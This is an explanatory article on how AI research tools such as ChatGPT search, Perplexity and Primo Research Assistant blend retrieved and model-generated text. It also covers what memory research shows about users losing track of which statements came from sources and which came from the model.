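# Users confusing generated text with retrieved sources in AI research tools

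## How AI research tools combine retrieved and generated text

AI research tools answer a question in prose and show documents alongside the answer. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, and Google's Gemini and AI Overviews do this for the open web, and Primo Research Assistant does it for library catalogues. Older search engines return a list of links and leave the reading to the user, whereas these tools use a language model to do some or all of the reading and write the answer.

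In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches passages and a language model writes an answer with those passages in view. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) credits this design to Lewis and colleagues (2020). The user gets both retrieved and generated text on one page. Retrieved text existed in a stored document before anyone asked the question, and the tool fetched it. Generated text is what a language model composes in reply, whether or not it draws on fetched documents. A model can write without any documents, using what it learned in training, which researchers call its parametric memory (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts).

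An AI research tool that retrieves passages can still draw on what its model learned in training. A single reply can contain a sentence copied from a page, a sentence that rewords the page, and a sentence the model could have written without it, all in the same typeface. Someone who returns to the answer a week later, or repeats it to a colleague, may not know which was which and may present the model's text as something they found in a source.

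### From question to answer

*Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*, Ex Libris' manual for a library search tool, describes how the tool answers a question. A language model turns the user's question into a Boolean query that joins several phrasings with OR. The tool runs the query on a large index of scholarly records and takes up to 30 of the top results. It re-ranks these using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and keeps five. The tool then gives the model the five abstracts and instructs it to write an overview with inline references. The user receives the overview and the five sources.

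The model never receives the articles themselves. The overview may also leave some of the five sources unused, though all five appear in the source list. CARLI, a consortium of Illinois libraries, notes in *Primo VE Research Assistant* that users cannot easily tell what the index leaves out, such as news and the collections of Elsevier and JSTOR.

Web tools follow much the same steps but have more freedom at each one. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the model can decide from the question whether to search. When it searches, it rarely uses the user's words. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, captured the data that ChatGPT's website streams to the browser while it answers. They put 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, to the GPT-5.5 Instant setting 20 times each, and no search query matched the question as asked in any of the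 1,600 runs. About 70% of the runs on Chinese questions searched only in English. A slower setting, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged almost 12 queries per answer over about three rounds of searching.

A model's parametric memory, which it acquires in training, affects the search queries it writes. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, replayed 651 questions about American home internet through the API of a small ChatGPT model and logged its searches. More than a quarter of the queries contained a brand that the user had not named. A brand appeared in the queries 67% of the time if the model would have recommended it for the same question without search, and 11% of the time otherwise. The model's prior knowledge can therefore influence which text the tool retrieves.

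Ranking and selection then cut the material down. The replayed model consulted about 26 pages per question and cited three, mostly from the top of its own list. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Jiang and colleagues found a similar narrowing on the ChatGPT website, from about 23 main candidates to between six and seven cited pages, though their count includes supporting pages that the user may not see listed separately. All 22,315 cited addresses that Chen and Koudas logged were among the pages the search had returned, so none of those links were invented, though this may not hold for other models or other kinds of questions. The finding also does not show that any particular sentence came from the page linked to it.

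"Consulted" also suggests that the model reads more than it does. OpenAI lists searching, opening a page and searching within a page as separate actions. Only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can open a page or search within it. A model that doesn't open a page works from what the search returns, usually a title, an address and a snippet. In the GPT-5.5 Instant runs that Jiang and colleagues recorded, 83% of cited snippets and 98% of uncited ones had fewer than 500 characters, or roughly 80 English words.

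RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026) directly counts opened pages and reports that ChatGPT opens about one in every 80 pages it retrieves, and only in thinking mode. RESONEO is a search-marketing agency with a commercial interest in the subject. The exact ratio must depend on its mix of questions and accounts, but the pattern fits OpenAI's own description.

The model then writes the answer a fragment of a word at a time. The retrieved passages and the model's training both influence every choice, and the ordinary pipeline does not record which was decisive. Of the brands that the replayed ChatGPT model mentioned unprompted, 46% did not appear on any page it cited.

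Search also changes how the prose sounds. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real Google queries through GPT-4o mini with and without web search. With search, the average answer grew from 87 to 140 words, while the share of tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell by 40%. Because the study measured whole answers, it doesn't show whether the remaining hedges appear in the sentences generated from memory, and readers would be unwise to assume they do.

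AI research tools add the visible form of citations last. For each citation, OpenAI's interface returns a web address, a title and the part of the answer it belongs to. Google returns similar data for Gemini, pairing segments of the answer with web sources. Both point to a page, and the user has to find the relevant lines.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a system that splits the supplied documents into sentences and attaches to each claim the sentences that support it. Connecting phrases such as "According to the document" get no citation. For each citation, the model outputs only a pointer, and software fills in the passage from the document. The developer Simon Willison links this to an older pattern, Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting", in which software copies the quotations so that the model cannot alter them.

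### One answer taken apart

Suppose someone asks whether street lamps keep bats off the roads in a valley. The tool fetches a wildlife trust's survey and a council notice about lighting hours, and replies as follows. The answer and both documents are invented for this example.

> The survey found "no bats within forty metres of any lit lamp". Volunteers walked the valley's roads with detectors on sixty summer nights. Bats can use those roads again after midnight, when the council now turns the lamps off. Most European bats hunt by echolocation.

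The tool links every sentence in its answer to the survey, and also links the sentence about midnight to the council notice. The survey does contain the quoted words. It also contains a description of the fieldwork, which the model reworded, and an introductory paragraph on echolocation. That paragraph made no difference to the answer, because the model would have written its sentence on echolocation from memory anyway.

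"Where did this come from?" can now be a question about provenance, support, or authorship. Provenance is where the claim originated, whether in a particular passage or in the model's parametric memory. Support is whether the cited passage backs the claim, regardless of the claim's origin. Authorship is who composed the words on the screen.

| Part of the invented answer | Provenance | Support from the links | Authorship |
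|---|---|---|---|
| The quotation about lamps | The survey | Full, word for word | The wildlife trust |
| The sixty nights | The survey | Full | The model |
| Bats back after midnight | Both documents, joined by the model | Partial | The model |
| Echolocation | Parametric memory | Full | The model |

A user who opens the two pages linked in the midnight sentence will find that both are accurate but neither makes the sentence's claim. The survey covers only lit lamps, and the notice covers only switching times. The claim also assumes that bats return to a road once it goes dark, which is plausible but in neither document. Even so, the two links make this sentence look like the best sourced of the four.

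The fieldwork sentence has sound provenance and support, but anyone who pastes it into an essay inside quotation marks misattributes a language model's wording to the wildlife trust. The real quotation will match its source if software copied it, but if the model retyped it, someone has to compare the two.

The echolocation sentence is a difficult case because nothing in it is false and its link checks out. Abbas and colleagues, building on work by Wallat and colleagues (2025), define the terms that distinguish it from the others. A citation is correct if the cited passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced the claim. A citation that is correct but not faithful is post-rationalised.

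Abbas and colleagues test causal influence by changing the fetched passages. They take a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replace it throughout the passages with a false one, and ask again. If the model now gives the false value, it was relying on the passages, and if it repeats the original value, it was relying on memory. In the invented case, if the survey were rewritten so that its bats hunt by smell, the model would, by stipulation, still write "echolocation". In the real models they studied, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model.

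A retrieved passage can be evidence for a claim even if the model generated the claim first. For example, a paragraph explaining that bats echolocate is evidence that they do. Abbas and colleagues' argument that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce therefore seems too strong. However, when a model generates a claim and then attaches a passage that agrees, the user sees no sign of passages that disagree, and the link makes the answer look like the result of a search. A supporting passage may be enough for someone who wants only to know whether the claim is true, but not for someone who has to state how they know, such as a student describing a literature search or a lawyer vouching for a citation.

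Support is also the only one of the three that users can settle by clicking a citation. Testing provenance requires rerunning the question with altered documents, which ordinary users can't do. Users have little besides quotation marks to help them judge authorship.

### Cases that strain the distinction

A chatbot with search switched off will probably quote the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* exactly if asked. Jane Austen is the author of that sentence, which has been in print since 1813, but its provenance in the answer is parametric memory. It is therefore generated text under the definitions above. Users need to know that the tool retrieved no document to produce the wording. The risk of error is slight for Austen but greater for an obscure court judgment. Abbas and colleagues cite earlier work in which parametric memory sufficed for popular subjects and failed for rare ones.

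Generated summaries also appear inside database records. Just before the holidays in 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery, a scholarly society, added AI-generated summaries to the article pages of its digital library. The pages showed the summary by default and put the authors' own abstract behind a tab, according to the digital-libraries blog WS-DL (2026). In *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers*, Heckel (2026) announced that SciSummary had become the library's default summary provider and, by the vendor's own count, was processing more than 300,000 papers.

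A summary written by a language model may already be stored in a database record before anyone asks a question. When a tool fetches that summary, it is retrieved text, even though a model generated it. A student who copies it into a bibliography as "the abstract" is right about where it came from but wrong about who wrote it. The same would be true of a machine-written headnote above a judgment in a legal database.

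Mistaking generated text for a retrieved source can matter because the human authors may never have approved the text. In Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected*, a bushfire researcher reported errors in an AI summary of one of his papers, and the journal's editorial department never replied.

When a tool retrieves snippets, the model receives only a couple of lines of a page or an article's abstract, but the link at the end of its sentence points to the whole page or article. The claim comes from the fragment, and the full page may not support it. For example, the next paragraph on the page might limit the finding to one species or withdraw it. The fragment may not even use the page's own wording. RESONEO reports that the news snippets ChatGPT received from one of its search indexes were rewritten summaries that appeared nowhere on the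 page. This is another commercial study, and the point needs better evidence. If it holds, ChatGPT was paraphrasing summaries and linking to pages that didn't contain them.

The last case is a page that the tool fetched, read and cited properly, but that another language model wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often this happens. They entered 712 real user questions on politics, health and the environment into the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and collected 26,266 distinct cited pages. Their software could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 3,056 of those, about 16%. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. Nearly all the flagged pages (97.1%) were outside the 25 most-cited domains, so users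 encountered them mainly on sites they had little reason to know.

Allaham and Diakopoulos regard 16% as a lower bound on the share of AI-written pages among cited pages with extractable text. In their trials, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts but missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. The analysis excluded 7,112 PDFs, images and dead links. If none of them was AI-written, the share among all cited pages would be closer to 12%.

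*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov et al., 2026) similarly found that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even at equal search rank.

Some of the pages that AI research tools retrieve were themselves written by AI. A user who clicks the link to one of them finds a real page that contains the claim. Retrieved text is therefore not always human writing, and a user can correctly identify a passage as retrieved but wrongly assume that a person wrote it.

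### Five failures

People lose track of where text came from in different ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Not noticing happens during reading, when the user never registers which words came from a document and which the model composed. Forgetting happens later, when a user who did register the difference remembers the claim but not its origin. Misunderstanding the tool means having a wrong mental model, a mistaken belief about how the tool produces answers, such as the belief that a chatbot looks everything up. A user is misled by the tool when the answer itself carries a false sign of origin, like the survey link on the echolocation sentence, so that even an attentive and well-informed reader draws the wrong conclusion. Misreporting means telling other people something false about where the content came from, either by honest mistake or as a lie.

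## How people judge where a memory came from

People often remember a claim after forgetting where they read or heard it. Psychologists distinguish between item memory, which is memory for the claim itself, and source memory, which is memory for where it came from. Someone who read the invented answer about bats a month ago may be sure they saw "sixty summer nights" somewhere but have no idea whether the figure came from the survey, the tool or a colleague.

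In 1993 the psychologists Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the source-monitoring framework, an account of how people work out where a memory came from. They call the mental processes involved source monitoring. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas*, a 2013 review of research on accidental plagiarism, judged the framework the most plausible explanation of that error.

### The source-monitoring framework

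The framework is based on the proposal that memories carry no label stating where they came from. People infer the origin from whatever else comes to mind with the memory. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which Johnson co-wrote, lists the features they use: sensory detail, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice; context, such as place and time; meaning; emotional tone; and traces of mental work done at the time, such as reasoning or imagining. Someone whose memory of a news story includes a voice but no pictures will probably conclude that it was on the radio and not on television.

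People usually judge where a memory came from quickly. A claim comes to mind with some of its features, and the person weighs these or compares them with what memories from each possible source are normally like. Sometimes people reason more slowly and check the memory against other knowledge. A train ticket in a pocket can confirm a half-remembered journey, and another person's account can cast doubt on it. A user who read the bat answer could reason that a council notice about lighting hours probably didn't mention echolocation.

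Reality monitoring is the special case in which people decide whether they perceived something or only thought it. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of wondering whether one took one's medicine or just thought about taking it. Traces of mental work help people decide, because thoughts tend to leave more of them, while perceived events leave more sensory and contextual detail. The same entry mentions people trying to recall whether they read about an alien invasion in a tabloid or a news magazine. Traces of mental work should help much less in that case, because both sources are external and the readers composed neither text.

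Garrison and colleagues tested reality monitoring on 45 native English speakers, using familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants either saw or heard the whole pair, or received the first word and had to supply the second. They then said the pair aloud or in their heads. In the test they received the first word again and said whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never encountered the pair. They recognised 89.8% of the pairs they had completed themselves and 82.8% of those they had received whole. When they got the origin wrong, they more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. They were also less accurate about origin when the words were spoken than when they were written. The researchers had expected this because an imagined word resembles a heard word more than a printed one. Earlier work they cite found that people who imagined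 words in a speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had heard the speaker say them.

A user of a research tool may therefore mistake their own idea for something they read. Someone who reads the bat answer and concludes that the council should switch the lamps off earlier might later remember that conclusion as the survey's recommendation.

### False fame and borrowed ideas

A feeling of familiarity can influence people's judgement even when they have forgotten its source. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) showed this with names in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*. In their second experiment, 40 students read aloud a list of 40 names of people who were not famous. Half the students gave the list their full attention, while the others also had to listen for runs of three odd numbers in a stream of digits.

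The experimenters then told all the students that none of the names they had read was famous, and asked them to pick out the famous people from a longer list of 30 of the old names, 30 new obscure ones and 60 moderately famous ones. Anyone who remembered reading a name could safely reject it. Afterwards, most of the students took a separate test of which names they recognised from the first list.

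| Attention while reading | Old obscure names called famous | New obscure names called famous | Old names recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19% | 31% | 63% |
| Divided | 27% | 17% | 30% |

Students who had paid full attention called the names from the list famous less often than new names, because they could remember where they had seen them. Distracted students called the names from the list famous more often than the new ones. The names seemed familiar, but these students often could not recall the list, so they mistook the familiarity for fame.

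Distraction did not seem to reduce the familiarity gained from reading a name. Jacoby and colleagues estimated how often students called a name famous when they did not recognise it from the list. With full attention, the estimates were 51% for old names and 31% for new ones. With divided attention, they were 39% and 19%. Reading a name therefore added 20 percentage points in both groups. These estimates come from group averages because no student took both tests on the same names.

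Distraction while judging fame had much the same effect. In a third experiment, all the students read the names with full attention, but half listened to the digits while they judged fame. This half called 28% of the old obscure names famous and 14% of the new ones. Delay had a similar effect in other experiments that Jacoby published the same year with Kelley, Brown and Jasechko. A textbook summary, Macmillan's *Memory for Names*, gives the delay as 24 hours.

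The students in these experiments judged fame and did not have to name a source, so the results are only indirect evidence about source memory. Similarly, a claim might seem well established to a user of a research tool because they have seen it before, even though they saw it only in a chatbot's answer.

Brown and Murphy, also in 1989, studied unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, in which people mistake other people's ideas for their own. Participants in groups of four took turns naming members of a category. According to the website of SMU, Brown's university, the categories were sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, and each person named four items in each. Participants then tried to write down their own four items per category, and then to think of four new ones that nobody had mentioned. The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia* (2014) quotes the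 results from a book by the psychologist Ronald Kellogg. When recalling their own items, 75% of participants included at least one that was not theirs, and 70% plagiarised at least once when producing new ones. Nearly all the plagiarised items came from other group members.

Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) reports a much lower figure from the same research, 3 to 9% of cases. The two figures are compatible because the lower one is the share of answers that were plagiarised, while the higher one is the share of participants who plagiarised at least once. Each participant had 16 items to recall. If 8% of answers were plagiarised and each slip was independent, about 74% of participants would slip at least once (1 − 0.92^16). The lower figure is the better guide to how likely a given claim is to be misattributed.

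Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, raise two problems with the original method. Participants who had contributed four items had to write down four, even if they could remember only two, so some may have filled the gaps with items they knew or suspected were not theirs. The method also could not detect the opposite error, in which someone wrongly credits their own idea to a partner.

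Hollins and colleagues had people work in pairs and then asked them to recall either their own ideas or their partner's, usually without requiring a fixed number. Participants sometimes recalled their partner's ideas as their own, but they more often recalled their own ideas as their partner's. Both errors increased after a delay. In a final experiment, participants reported every idea that came to mind and marked which ones belonged to the source in question. The delay made only the marking worse, as one would expect if people forget the features that identify an idea's source before they forget the idea itself.

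Participants in *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993) plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. They alternated with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, then tried to recall the words they had found themselves. The length of the delay and how thoroughly they had processed the words both affected the rate. These error rates evidently depend a great deal on the task, and no single figure will apply to people who use AI research tools.

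### Asking witnesses about sources

Witnesses to an event sometimes report details that they only read about afterwards. Lindsay and Johnson (1989) asked whether these witnesses had lost the information about where a detail came from, or still had it but didn't use it. *And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993), a master's thesis that repeated the study, describes the design. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half of them read an accurate text, and the other half read one that mentioned objects that were not in the picture. In the memory test, half of each group answered yes or no when asked whether each item had been in the picture. The rest said whether each item had appeared in the picture, the text, both or neither.

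Misled participants who answered yes or no tended to accept the false objects. The effect disappeared among those who had to choose a source. Both groups had read the same misleading text, so those who chose a source must have kept enough information to tell the text from the picture, and the question prompted them to use it.

Alternatively, the yes/no participants may have known that they had only read about an object and said yes anyway because they trusted the text. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment that asked participants whether they remembered *seeing* the item. They also removed wording from the source test that might have warned people about objects found only in the text, and they got the same result.

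Both experiments tested people right after they read the text. Nuest added a week's delay, expecting that even the source question might then fail, but the question still prevented the effect. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same pattern in 128 older people. The misleading text influenced those who took a yes/no test but not those who took a source test.

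These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Seeing a picture and reading a text leave quite different memories, so participants had good evidence of the source once the question prompted them to look for it. Nuest also found that people with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were more open to misleading suggestions. This may be because they had pictured what they read, which would make their memory of the text more like a memory of the picture.

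### Guessing from plausibility

When people cannot remember a source, they usually still give an answer. They guess which source would typically have said such a thing, so they attribute a statement that sounds like a left-wing newspaper to the left-wing newspaper. This works well only when statements are typical of their sources.

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, separated this kind of guessing from real memory. They showed 122 students 80 statements about invented brands. A separate panel had earlier judged half of the statements credible, such as one saying that some glucose tablets had done well in a standardised comparison, but not the other half, such as one saying that only one brand of cornflakes makes breakfast irresistible. Each statement appeared under either a red label reading "Advertisement" or a blue label reading "Foundation for Brand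 Testing", a fictitious independent institute. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so a statement's credibility gave no information about its source.

The students rated how credible each statement was, spent about ten minutes on a digit-memory task, and then took a surprise test. They were more likely to attribute the dubious statements to advertising, whichever label had been on them, because they guessed from what advertisements are usually like.

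The ratings also help to separate two of the five failures, not noticing and forgetting. While reading, the students rated the credible statements 0.71 points higher under the institute's label than under the advertising label, on a scale from −3 to +3, so they had plainly noticed the labels. In the later test, the gap fell to 0.27 points. A low score on a source test could mean that a reader forgot the label or never noticed it, so an experiment also needs a measure taken during reading.

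### Separating memory from guessing

Because people guess, the share of sources they identify correctly is a poor measure of what they remember. *Response Strategies in Source Monitoring* made this argument about earlier studies and proposed a multinomial processing tree model to account for guessing. A processing tree shows the ways someone could reach each possible answer and gives each branch a probability. "Multinomial" means there are more than two possible answers. Bell and colleagues used a later version of this model.

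Suppose a researcher gives people AI answers to read, in which some statements come from documents and others from the model's parametric memory. The researcher then mixes these statements with new ones and asks the reader to label each "document", "model" or "new". Five probabilities describe what the reader does. The values here are invented.

| Symbol | Probability that the reader ... | Value |
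|---|---|---|
| D | recognises a statement from the answers | 0.80 |
| d | remembers its source, having recognised it | 0.05 |
| a | guesses "document", having recognised it but lost its source | 0.90 |
| b | guesses that an unrecognised statement was in the answers | 0.30 |
| g | guesses "document" for such a statement | 0.90 |

A reader can correctly answer "document" by remembering the source, by recognising the statement and guessing its source, or by guessing twice. The probabilities of the three routes add up:

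P(correct) = D × d + D × (1 − d) × a + (1 − D) × b × g

With the invented values, this is 0.040 + 0.684 + 0.054 = 0.778. Readers identify 86% of the old statements as old, by recognition or by a lucky guess, and 0.778 is about 90% of that. They remember the source of only one in twenty of the statements they recognise, but this result would make their memory for sources seem excellent.

Mixing in statements from the model doesn't necessarily expose this. Suppose readers assume that statements with exact figures come from documents and general remarks come from the model, and guess accordingly nine times out of ten for each type. If the answers follow that pattern, readers will get about 90% right for both sources. But when the model supplied an exact figure from memory, the chance that readers correctly answer "model" is 0.040 + 0.076 + 0.006, or 0.122. That is 14% of the cases in which they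 identify the statement as old. Readers do worst on the model's figures, which are among the statements where a mistake about the source could matter most.

Researchers can recover the true source memory by assigning sources at random, as Bell and colleagues did with their labels, so that content no longer hints at the source. In the invented case, readers would then answer "document" for 77.8% of the figures from documents and 73.8% of those from the model. If recognition and source memory are the same for both sources, this four-point difference equals D × d, and dividing it by 0.80 gives back the 5%. New statements also help because they have no source to remember, so any source readers give them must be a guess.

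The two-source version of the model has eight parameters, because recognition and source memory may differ between sources and new statements have a separate recognition rate. The data provide only six independent proportions, so Bell and colleagues assumed that students recognised old statements equally well from either source and identified new ones at the same rate. They also assumed that students guessed sources in the same way whether or not they had recognised the statement. The resulting model fitted the data, and a second experiment with a third, unlabelled group of statements let them test the assumptions more directly.

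In this analysis, the students recognised 77% of the credible statements and 83% of the dubious ones. Source memory was far lower, ranging from 37% for credible statements from the institute to 2% (with a standard error of 12 points) for dubious statements from advertisements. In the second experiment, with 111 students, the source memory estimates ranged from zero to 24%. The students had forgotten most of what they knew about the labels within about ten minutes.

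The test was hard because the students did not know it was coming, and few people would try to remember who said what about 80 imaginary products. But users who skim an AI answer don't usually expect to be tested on it either.

### When quotation, paraphrase and invention look alike

In Bell and colleagues' experiments, each source had its own label and colour. In an AI answer, quotation, paraphrase and invention usually appear in the same typeface on the same screen, so there is little sensory detail to help people identify the source. Context doesn't help either, because the topic is the same throughout and the model's rewording gives even the paraphrased material the tone of the rest. Readers also put the same effort into every sentence, so they can't use traces of mental work to tell the three apart. Quotation marks do set some words apart, but they are a small detail to remember, and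 a user who repeats the claim in their own words has no reason to keep them.

According to the framework, users should remember many of the claims but hardly any of their sources. In the tree model, D stays high while d falls towards zero, and people's answers depend almost entirely on how they guess. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, a study of plagiarism, offers some support. In its three experiments, perceptual similarity, distraction and the setting in which people tried to remember all influenced how readily they took others' responses for their own.

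Users who guess where a statement came from would make systematic errors. An invented statistic sounds like something from a report, so they should tend to attribute it to a document. They might attribute a vague but genuine sentence from the survey to the model. A user who believes the tool looks everything up will guess "document" for nearly everything, and will be right often enough to have little reason to question that belief.

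Asking users where a claim came from should help them less than it helped Lindsay and Johnson's witnesses, who had to tell a picture from a text. If users remember nothing that distinguishes a document from the model, they can't answer correctly except by guessing. Opening the document should help more, because users then see a page with a different layout and have to search for the relevant lines, which gives them details to remember that the answer alone would not.

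These predictions may stretch the research too far. In the laboratory, every item had one definite source, such as the partner who proposed it or the institute whose label it carried. A sentence in an AI answer may have several. The model combined two documents to produce the claim that bats return after midnight, so there is no straightforward answer to whether the claim came from a document or the model, and a user who attributes it to the survey is partly right.

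The framework can account for much of this, because it concerns the features people remember and does not require each memory to have one source. A user may remember that a claim was related to the survey but forget who worded it, and researchers can ask about the two separately. Lindsay and Johnson's source test let participants answer "both", but that meant an object had appeared in both the picture and the text, which is simpler than a claim whose parts come from different sources. Blending should also make the problem worse, since it removes differences that laboratory participants could use to tell sources apart. Research on people who read several documents on one subject comes closer to the blended case.

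The objection does apply to the numbers. Bell and colleagues measured how well students remembered two labels on claims about products they had no interest in. Users may remember more if they asked the question and need the answer, or less if they return to it after a month. Experiments from 2026 have since applied the tree model directly to AI sources.

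## Experiments on memory for AI as a source

Someone who looks up facts using both chatbots and ordinary websites will probably remember many of the facts but very little about where each came from. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who—or What—Told You?* with 101 German speakers aged 18 to 50.

### Trivia from six websites

The researchers asked participants to imagine that they were preparing for a pub quiz by looking things up online. Participants first read short descriptions of six websites. Three had AI-written content, as ChatGPT does, and three had human-written content, as Wikipedia does. The researchers had used a pilot study to help choose the sites, and they did not point out that the sites fell into these two groups.

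Participants then saw 84 trivia statements, each in a simplified screenshot of one website. Half appeared on AI sites and half on human ones. The researchers chose statements that most people couldn't identify as true or false, and paired them with sites at random for each participant. After an unrelated task, participants took a surprise test that mixed the 84 statements with 42 new ones. For each statement, they had to name the website where they had seen it or say it was new.

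The pattern of wrong answers in this design helps show whether people remember the kind of site. Suppose someone read on ChatGPT that volleyball began in Massachusetts. If they remember only that it was an AI site, they will guess among the three AI sites, so they may say Gemini but won't say Wikipedia. If they don't remember even that, they will guess among all six sites. Metzger and colleagues used a version of the tree model with an extra branch for remembering the kind of site.

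| Estimated probability of ... | AI sites | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| recognising a statement | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| remembering the exact website | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| remembering the kind of website, having forgotten the exact one | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The model has a single recognition rate for human and AI sites. Memory for the human category was significantly above zero, and memory for the AI category was not. However, the standard errors were 0.05 and 0.06, so the data don't establish that people remember human sites better than AI ones.

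With these estimates, participants who correctly identified a statement as old would name the right kind of site 51% of the time for AI sites and 56% for human sites, compared with 50% by chance. They would name the exact site 18% and 22% of the time, respectively, compared with 17% by chance.

Participants' poor memory for exact websites suggests that they never paid attention to the sources. If they had noticed the sites but thought it didn't matter who wrote them, they should have remembered that some statements came from Wikipedia or ChatGPT in particular. They rarely did, although they remembered the statements well. The task also gave them little reason to look at the sites, because a pub quiz is scored only on the answers.

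Metzger and colleagues wanted to know whether people spontaneously sort online content into AI and human. They caution that participants may have ignored sources altogether, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would overlook AI authorship in particular.

Participants could also have noticed the sites and then forgotten them, as Bell and colleagues' students did with the advertising labels. Metzger and colleagues took no measure while people were reading, so their results can't rule this out. They plan a follow-up in the United States that makes the sources more noticeable.

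### A note below the text

A simpler experiment gives better evidence that people fail to notice when a text is attributed to AI. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) reports on 774 German adults who each received one short text, written by ChatGPT, about diets, supplements or snacks. For 383 participants, a sentence directly below the text said that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The other 391 saw no such sentence.

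Participants rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message passing the information on to a friend. The researchers then asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it. Among those who had seen a page with the note, 58.5% said it had not. The other 41.5% said it had, but only 135 people, or 35% of the group, could name ChatGPT or AI as the author. In the group without a note, 6.9% said the text had mentioned an author, so a few of the positive answers in the first group may have been guesses.

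Participants had only one text and one note to remember, and the question came just a few minutes after the note. Forgetting is therefore a less likely explanation than it is for 84 statements on six websites, though some participants may have read the note and forgotten it while writing their message. König and colleagues also mention that their participants belonged to an online survey panel and may not have read carefully, although all had passed two attention checks. People who want the information for themselves might read to the end.

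Readers with more education or more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to correctly name AI as the source. Each additional year of education multiplied the odds by 1.14, and each additional point on a nutrition knowledge test multiplied them by 1.15. Age, gender and a liking for technology made no reliable difference. König and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject are more aware of false claims about it, or have more attention to spare for the source.

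Of the 569 participants who wrote a usable message to a friend, only 17 (3%) mentioned AI, four of them to express distrust or doubt. The paper's discussion describes this 3% as a share of the people who noticed the note, but the 569 include people who were not shown one. If all 17 had seen the note, and participants with and without it were equally likely to write a usable message, the share among those with the note would be about 6%.

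### Ideas and sentences made with a chatbot

People can also forget AI involvement that they knew about at the time. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people in Britain and the United States work with a chatbot and tested them about a week later. Most of them (139) used AI at least several times a week.

In the first session, participants came up with five ideas, each one to three keywords long, for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They had a chatbot for half the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again with the chatbot for half of them. This produced all four combinations of who supplied the idea and who wrote the sentence.

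When participants worked with the chatbot, they had to copy its text into the answer box and could edit it only by deleting. When they worked alone, the software locked the chatbot and disabled pasting. They therefore knew, as they entered each idea or sentence, whether it came from the chatbot.

The second session took place a little over six days later, on average. Participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it and, if so, whether the idea and the wording had each been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory of their earlier work.

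| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Called the idea their own | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 62.3% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 20.7% | 89.2% |

The accuracy figures come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants. The fourth column follows from the third, because a participant who was wrong about a chatbot's idea must have called it their own.

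Participants did worst when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. They identified the idea's source correctly only 37.7% of the time, which is below chance, and claimed most of these ideas as their own. One possible explanation, based on the source-monitoring framework, is that writing a sentence about someone else's idea leaves traces of mental work that make the idea seem like one's own. Participants also saw the sentence but not the original keywords during the test, so they had to infer the idea from its wording.

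The fourth column shows how strongly the wording affected participants' answers. When the chatbot had supplied the idea, the share who called it their own fell, as it should, by 30 percentage points if the participant had written the sentence and by 43 if the chatbot had. But the share also fell when the chatbot had written the sentence, by 28 or 42 points depending on who had supplied the idea, even though the wording had no bearing on whose idea it was. Participants seem to have relied on who wrote the sentence about as much as on who had the idea.

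This would explain why people remember the source of mixed work least accurately. A person who reasons "I wrote this, so I must have thought of it" will be right only when the idea and the sentence have the same source.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent work supports memory, and suggest that people who must rely on memory do a whole piece of work either alone or with AI. Their figures support a weaker claim. The odds that participants would call an idea their own were about seven times higher for their own ideas than for the chatbot's. This ratio was nearly the same whoever had written the sentence, so participants could tell the two sorts of idea apart about equally well in both cases. They seem to have treated who wrote the sentence as a clue to whose idea it was. Consistent work made that clue correct, but does not seem to have improved memory for the idea itself.

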